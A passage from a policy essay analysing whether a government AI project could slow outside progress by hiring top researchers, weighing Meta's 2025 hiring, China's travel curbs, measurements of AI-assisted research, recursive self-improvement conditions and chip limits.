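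The failures may not matter, though, to a government trying to contain a capability. With a hundred independent groups, each with a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. At 1% each, it is still 63%. If the successful group publishes its model's parameters, as DeepSeek did, all the others have the capability too. Hiring away top researchers could therefore severely weaken most outside groups and still fail to contain the capability, unless it also reduced the number of groups or stopped them from sharing. The groups wouldn't actually be independent, since a shortage of chips or a missing idea could stop all of them at once, and that would help the project.

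### Meta's attempt to buy a team

Meta's hiring in 2025 is the closest case to a deliberate test of whether money can bring top researchers together. By then, only three of the fourteen people who wrote the first Llama paper still worked at the company, and Llama 4 had disappointed users that April. In June, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg personally recruited many of the researchers.

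Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that only a few senior people got offers on that scale. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* quotes Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, describing American salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Few of these contracts are public, and competitors and recruits have reasons to exaggerate the sums.

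Meta hired dozens of people within about two months, including at least eight from OpenAI. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT and became the new laboratory's chief scientist. Other researchers refused Meta's offers. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, reportedly turned down a package that could have been worth more than a billion dollars over several years, but joined Meta a few months later. Meta disputed the reported figure. At least two recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks. Yann LeCun, Meta's most famous AI scientist, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company based on a different approach to AI.

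The results are mixed so far. Axios reported the release of Muse Spark, Meta's first model under Wang, in April 2026, about ten months after the hiring began. In June, Anthropic had the highest score on the index that yaroslavvb uses, so a year of expensive recruiting hadn't put Meta in front. Meta's management may explain this more than its recruits do, and a year is a short time to assemble a team and train a large model.

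Meta's campaign was too small to show whether losing elite researchers slows a laboratory, which is the more important question for a talent brake, even if each of them was worth a great deal. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, in the middle of the campaign. Suppose a company with 470 contributors, the number credited on GPT-5, loses ten people who are each ten times as productive as the average. It loses 21% of its research input. With the earlier exponent of 0.5 for duplicated work, its pace falls by 11%, and a model due in twelve months arrives about six weeks late, a delay that nobody outside the company would notice.

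### Could a project hire most of the elite and keep them?

A large government could afford to hire most top AI researchers. Paying $100 million each to the roughly 150 people whom David Luan would trust with a frontier model would cost $15 billion, about what Meta paid for its share of Scale AI. Paying $10 million each to the estimated 5,000 technical staff of the top companies would cost $50 billion. Governments rarely pay such salaries, but a project that contracts the work to existing companies, as MacAskill suggests, could let those companies set the pay.

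A sanctioned project might also be able to hire researchers for less than Meta did. Meta had to outbid OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because each of them could use a good researcher to improve its products. If frontier training were legal only inside the project, nobody else could use these researchers' skills as profitably, and anyone who wanted to work on the most advanced systems would have to join it. Most of these researchers already work for a few American companies, so the project might mainly need to keep them when it took those companies over.

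Keeping them would be harder. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If the same share left in every two-year period, 41% of an original group would remain after eight years at Anthropic's rate and 17% at Meta's. These projections may overstate the project's losses, because people who have stayed for two years are probably more likely to stay on, and many of those who left in the past went to rival frontier laboratories, which would no longer exist. But to delay outsiders for eight years, the project would have to keep its researchers that long, and everyone who left would take knowledge of several years of unpublished methods with them.

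Security rules would deter some candidates from joining. In 2019 and 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies and found that more of them felt positive or neutral than negative about work funded by the Defense Department, which is mildly encouraging for the project. But the respondents were considering a contract they could finish and leave, at ordinary companies where they could still publish, travel and talk to friends about their work. Nobody seems to have surveyed leading researchers about whether they would accept years of seclusion, and their answers might depend heavily on whether they thought superintelligence was dangerous.

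Open letters are no substitute for such a survey, because people who sign them may not act on them. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen reportedly resigned over it. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, but the board reinstated him before any of them had to leave. Similarly, a person could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter about the pace of AI development, and still refuse to work for a government, move house or stop publishing. Some of the people most worried about AI might refuse to join the project because it would be building AI.

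The OpenAI episode suggests that researchers may move as a group. If a few respected leaders joined the project, many of their colleagues might follow, and if those leaders refused, money might not be enough to attract the others. Recruiting could therefore depend on a few early decisions, and small changes in the project's terms could greatly affect how many researchers join.

China has made its researchers much harder to hire. In May 2026 it began to require some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get permission before travelling abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* in The Straits Times. Officials choose people by their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes further rules, in force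 since July, that restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad or training people across borders in connection with prohibited exports. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in September the authorities told some executives that their spouses and children would also need approval, even for short trips. It adds that this isn't a complete ban and that nobody outside the government knows how many families it covers.

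Buying an entire company may not avoid these limits. When Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, the Chinese government demanded that Meta undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China.

The restrictions also show that a government can try to keep elite researchers without paying them or putting them in one laboratory. They don't slow outsiders much by themselves, because they don't stop anyone from publishing. They may backfire, since The Straits Times notes that ambitious engineers may now have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. A project that wanted Chinese researchers would have its best chance with those who leave early, before anyone could know which of them would become elite.

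## Measurements of AI-assisted AI research

Outsiders who lost most of their best researchers might use AI systems to do some of the missing work. Leading AI companies already use agents in most of their research. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. How much they would help outsiders depends on which parts of research they can do. Writing code and running experiments take up most of a researcher's day, but the best researchers may matter most for choosing what to try.

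### How much help would be enough

Suppose that the project hires the people who supplied a share $s$ of outsiders' research input, and that AI then makes everyone who remains $u$ times as productive. Outsiders' input is now $u(1-s)$ times what it was, so they regain their old speed when

$$u = \frac{1}{1-s}.$$

To regain their earlier pace, researchers outside the project need a twofold uplift from AI if they lost half of their input, a fivefold uplift if they lost 80%, and a twentyfold uplift if they lost 95%. These figures don't depend on $\lambda$, the exponent for duplicated work that affected earlier calculations, because the same input produces the same pace.

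Even if outsiders regain the old speed, the hiring still slows them, because AI would also have helped the elite researchers if they had stayed outside. The table shows how many years outsiders need to close the hundredfold gap, assuming $\lambda = 0.5$ and a threefold yearly gain at the old speed.

| Uplift from AI | Project has hired 80% of input | Project has hired nobody |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 4.2 |
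| 2× | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 5× | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 20× | 2.1 | 0.9 |

The hiring makes outsiders take about 2.2 times as long in every row. But the delay shrinks from 5.2 years without AI to 2.3 with a fivefold uplift and 1.2 with a twentyfold one. Hiring could therefore achieve little for a government that wants to gain several years, even if no AI system is as good as an elite researcher.

These uplifts apply to research as a whole, which is harder to speed up than any one task. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work $k$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall uplift is

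$$u = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to work out how much faster a program runs on several processors. Even if AI does its share $f$ of the work instantly, the uplift can't exceed $1/(1-f)$, so a fivefold uplift requires AI to take over at least 80% of the work. If AI does that 80% only four times as fast, the uplift is 2.5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company ran into this limit when its Claude models began to produce more code than people could easily review.

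### Writing code

Good evidence shows that agents write most of the code at a leading company, but the evidence on how much time this saves is much weaker. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code.

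Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. That is close to the fivefold uplift outsiders would need to make up for losing 80% of their input, but there are good reasons to discount it. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

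Other estimates are lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR survey in which technical workers put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and an experiment in which early-2025 tools made experienced programmers less productive. The tools have improved a lot since then, but a twofold gain in coding alone would still leave outsiders well short of break-even.

### Running experiments towards a fixed goal

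Agents do best when somebody else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI system run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The speedup depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code is, so a 52-fold result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. The comparison with the human is more informative because both start from the same code.

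Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on a task closer to research. They asked the agents to find training methods that reduce each of ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattering the user. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing methods and sharing their results. For each method, the agents could train a small model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip, and they could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

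The score on each test measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed. If the original model scored 40% and the trained one 70%, the method closed half the gap. The researchers combined the scores from several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve the model on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

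For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. The winning methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

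The humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities, which suggests that even experienced people need several attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison between agents and humans. But outsiders trying to replace lost staff may care little whether the contest was fair. The humans earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Five agents working for two days cost under $1,000.

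Agents had earlier done well on the related problem of getting a weak AI system to supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. According to Anthropic, agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size production models, which is a serious problem for using small experiments to improve large systems.

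These tests resemble catch-up progress more than work at the frontier. Outsiders trying to match the project know what level of capability they want and can measure both the score and the compute used, so agents have a clear target. The project has to decide what to build next, which is harder to turn into a score.

Progress on such targets may still run out quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives two reasons. Some methods have limited room to improve, so code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Improvements to one part of training also matter less once other parts use most of the compute. If two processes each use half of the compute and agents reduce the first one's share to zero, total efficiency only doubles. Outsiders might therefore get a large initial gain from agents and then slow down until someone improves the part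 that agents can't.

### Choosing what to try

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence on this harder part in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference but were not yet public. The questions were how far developers can control the personas of language models, and how to detect changes in tabular data that make a model unreliable. The agents had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model itself, extra chips for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

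The agents did almost all of the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although the researchers had to patch one software bug. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The researchers also noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

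Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too early and settled for weak negative results. One considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Each agent spent less than half of its budget for using the model.

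A repeat of one experiment using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced similar failures, so a defect in the first setup is a less likely explanation. But two research questions are a very small sample. The graders had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and even stronger models have appeared since.

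Good judgement is worth more when feedback is slow or ambiguous, which may explain why the results from Chen and from Kirgis seem to conflict on whether agents need human direction. In Chen and colleagues' test, 30 searches that each started from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. A bad idea in those problems gets a low score within an hour, so agents can recover from a poor start. In the problems Kirgis and colleagues chose, an agent had to decide whether an idea had failed or the experiment had been too weak to tell.

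Anthropic tested smaller choices using 129 moments from real sessions in which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. It asked Claude models what they would have done next, and a separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human's choice 64% of the time. But in another 127 moments, when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time, so the 64% figure doesn't show that Claude generally chooses better than Anthropic's researchers.

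Evidence on how well AI agents choose what to try is thinner than evidence on how well they code. It suggests that agents can already help a researcher who has gone wrong, and that their ideas can replace researchers' ideas where quick tests sort good from bad. It does not show that agents could have recognised the value of an invention like the transformer from a few early experiments.

### What companies report about their own pace

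Companies measure agents' contribution to everyday research more broadly, but outsiders can't check the results. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised. More than 90% of the work reached at least the next level down, where Claude does large pieces under close direction, and none was fully autonomous.

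According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic derived these ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. That access could eventually make the index easier to trust.

The 26% figure doesn't measure how much faster the company works. Suppose the shares measure working time, and the tasks Claude leads take people no time. If nothing else changed, Anthropic would work 1.35 times as fast. If the tasks on which Claude collaborates also took half as long, it would work 2.4 times as fast. Both estimates understate the time supervision takes, and they are still below five. They also fit Anthropic's separate finding, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, that it had not seen a sustained doubling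 of its pace of progress.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in the company's research organisation run for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents and gives little indication of how many researchers the agents could replace. The ratio counts the hours an agent runs, whether or not its work is useful.

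Agents at OpenAI also often need human help. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny share of what the agents write is high-level planning, which suggests that OpenAI's researchers still make most of the important choices. Outsiders with similar agents but weaker researchers might have more trouble knowing when to intervene.

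### Whether the gains feed on themselves

If better models speed up research, and that research produces even better models, outsiders might need fewer and fewer people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives the conditions under which such a loop would keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. Outsiders who were short of researchers and subject to a freeze on chips would be in roughly this position.

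The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than one. The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have been about threefold a year, so this ratio is 1. The second is $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), the proportional rise in research effort that comes from one extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The third converts efficiency into points on the same index, and data on past models put it at about 6.5. The condition is therefore

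$$1 \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1,$$

or $\varepsilon$ above about 0.15. Each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If AI assistance did not raise research productivity then, and Anthropic staff are right that it now raises it fourfold, each point increased productivity by about 9%, because $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points, which would make research about 1.9 times as productive. Sustaining the old pace would take three times the research effort, so this feedback loop is too weak to accelerate by itself.

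It would still help outsiders considerably. With $\varepsilon$ at this level, they could sustain threefold yearly gains if their other research inputs grew about 1.6-fold a year, instead of threefold. This figure is optimistic because the staff estimate is probably too high. But the economists also think $\varepsilon$ has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. A small error in any of the three numbers would move the threshold.

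A freeze on chips could stop the loop even if $\varepsilon$ were large enough, because many of the improvements might be scale-dependent. In an extreme case the economists consider, a better algorithm adds nothing once it needs more training compute than is available. Agents could then produce many excellent methods that outsiders could not use.

### Do weaker or stronger researchers gain more?

A project that hires the best researchers leaves outsiders with weaker ones on average, so its effect on progress elsewhere depends on which group benefits more from AI. In the case where elite researchers supplied 80% of research input, their share falls to 62% if AI makes them twice as productive and everybody else five times as productive, and hiring them then slows outside progress less. If the gains are reversed, their share rises to 91%.

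In some ordinary jobs, AI assistance helps weaker workers most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found this among customer-service staff, whose AI assistant suggested answers that resembled those of the best employees. The same might be true of routine skills in AI research. For example, someone who never learned to split a training run across many chips can now ask an agent to do it.

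Anthropic's test of next steps points in the same direction. Suppose that a weak researcher chooses badly half the time and a strong one a tenth of the time. If the models' suggestions beat 64% of the bad choices and 20% of the good ones, they improve on the weak researcher's choice 42% of the time and on the strong one's 24%. Neither should follow the models blindly, since the suggestions usually don't improve on the researcher's own choice. The weaker researcher has more to gain but may also be worse at recognising which suggestions to accept.

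Stronger researchers may have an advantage in that second skill. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviews mixed the most damaging criticisms with many trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. An experienced researcher could have picked out the most damaging ones immediately. Anthropic found in its Economic Index report that the education level of Claude's answers tends to match that of the user's input. This might mean that experts get more out of the model, or only that they ask harder questions.

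Agent use is very uneven. At OpenAI, the median member of the research organisation uses over $600 of AI output a day at customer prices, while the top tenth each use more than $7,000. If the heaviest users are also the best researchers, AI may be widening the differences between researchers. But the heaviest users could just as well be people whose work suits agents, and OpenAI's figures also include staff who manage projects or build infrastructure.

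In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed that AI had greatly raised the output of the best scientists at a large company while doing little for the weakest. His study deserves no weight, because MIT disavowed it in 2025 and said that it had no confidence in the data. No comparable study of AI researchers seems to exist, so we can still only guess whether agents narrow or widen the gap between strong and weak researchers. My best guess from the tests above is that they narrow it on problems with a quick, reliable score and widen it on open-ended problems.

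### Three kinds of access

Outsiders would benefit most if the project sold access to its best models. Their agents would then improve as the project's did, so the project's success would speed up its competitors. The project could reduce this effect by selling a weaker version. Anthropic already limits what Claude Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues did not test it. But much of the engineering in AI research is ordinary programming, so a model that is still useful to software companies would probably help outsiders too.

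If the project doesn't sell access to its models, outsiders can still use existing open-weight models, the best of which are fairly strong. In September 2026, the third-best open-weight model scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests of general ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the engineering in the repeat experiment but failed as a researcher, scored 47, and the two leading closed models scored 53. The index doesn't measure research ability, and neither Chen nor Kirgis tested an open-weight model.

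If the model doesn't change, the uplift it gives outsiders stops growing, except as they learn to use it better. If the uplift is twofold, they close the hundredfold gap in 6.6 years instead of 9.4. Better software around the model might increase the uplift, but in the one attempt that Kirgis and colleagues describe, they asked Fable 5 to redesign their agents' working instructions after some failed trial runs, and the changes didn't fix the main problems.

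Third, outsiders might keep improving the open-weight models. Every gain would then help with the next one, and anybody could copy it. Some improvements need few chips. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design further training for an early version of Opus 4.8, and about 2,400 examples brought that version close to the released model on ten behaviours, the only ones they measured. But Anthropic had already done the enormous initial training. Outsiders who wanted a much better starting model would need a large training run of their own, which a treaty would forbid.

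Hiring top researchers would therefore do most to slow algorithmic progress elsewhere if the project kept its models to itself and outsiders couldn't train new ones. Hiring alone wouldn't ensure either condition.

### Chips for the agents

Agents and the experiments they propose both need computing power. If renting an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, the $600 a day that OpenAI's median researcher spends on agents would rent ten H100s around the clock. The 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored could then run agents for fewer than two such researchers, with nothing left for experiments. Customer prices include a profit, so each researcher's agents probably use fewer than ten chips.

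Memory also limits which models 16 H100s can run. Artificial Analysis lists an open-weight Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 2.4 terabytes, but 16 H100s hold only 1.28 terabytes. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter would make it fit but leave little memory for running it. Smaller models would run easily but would be weaker researchers.

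Chips that are running agents can't also run experiments. Suppose outsiders have lost 80% of their research labour and use half their chips for agents, so they can run only half as many experiments. The next table gives the uplift in labour that would restore their old speed, based on the earlier formula with equal weights on labour and compute.

| How easily labour replaces compute (σ) | Uplift needed |
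|---|---|
| 2.58 | 8× |
| 1 | 10× |
| 0.5 | No uplift is enough |
| 0 | No uplift is enough |

If research labor and compute are strong complements, even perfect automated researchers can't make up for a lack of compute to run experiments. Because estimates of the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) conflict, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

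OpenAI's experience suggests that researchers value spare chips highly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the chips allocated to them in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. These figures don't show how productive the substitute work was, but a company with more researchers than ideas would have left more of those chips idle. OpenAI also expects compute to become a more important constraint as agents remove other constraints.

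Small experiments are less constrained. Chen and colleagues' five agents needed at most five chips at a time for training, which is well within the unmonitored allowance. However, the agents ran on Claude in someone else's data centre. Outsiders could do similar work if they had a capable model small enough to run on the remaining chips.

### When a few elite researchers stay outside

Automation could also make the researchers the project fails to hire much more important. Suppose elite researchers spend a fifth of their time choosing what to try and the rest carrying it out. If agents took over the execution, each researcher could direct five times as much research. If the project had hired 120 of the 150 people in David Luan's estimate, the remaining 30 could then direct as much research as all 150 did before.

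Anthropic speculates that future companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, though present evidence shows far smaller gains. Hiring 80% of top researchers might once have slowed outsiders considerably, but with even a tenfold gain, the project might need almost all of them, including those who dislike governments, live in China or leave after a few years.

The same automation makes each hire more valuable, because each person the project hires could have directed many agents elsewhere. It also makes a small group harder to notice. A government can see a company recruit a thousand engineers, but thirty people renting computing power under ordinary business names look much like any other customer. Their need for chips is the best remaining constraint, because a researcher who directs a hundred agents needs the computing power to run them.
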